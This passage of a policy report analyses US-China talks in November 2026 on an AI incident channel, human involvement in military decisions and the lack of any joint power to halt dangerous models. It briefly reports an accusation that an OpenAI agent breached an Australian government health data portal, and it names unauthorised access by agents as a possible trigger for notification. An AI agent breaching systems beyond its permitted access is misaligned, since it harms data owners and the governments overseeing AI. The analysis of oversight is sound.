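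The channel was still a plan when Bessent described it on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Neither measure would let one state halt the other's systems, or even oblige either to consider a halt. The two sides would use the channel to report failures to each other, but, unlike in coordinated pausing, they would not have to pause.

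A warning could still help. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. If a US company's agent breached a Chinese ministry's systems, a quick call from Washington might keep Beijing from treating the breach as an attack, and would tell Chinese officials which systems to disconnect.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that to set up the channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might be one trigger. Without domestic reporting rules, a government could learn of an incident too late to warn anyone, as OpenAI's slow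 discovery in July suggests.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", a change for a president who had resisted regulation. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

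Bessent described a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Even if both sides keep to it, it concerns who may start military action, apparently requires only one person's involvement, and gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

The two sides planned another round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that America is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep going.

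The talks also remain part of the trade negotiations, in which the two governments are bargaining over tariffs, chips and rare minerals. That has helped get AI onto the agenda of leaders who meet often. But if they ever discussed a shared power to halt, each could trade its consent for a concession on something else, and whether a dangerous model kept running could depend on a dispute over minerals.
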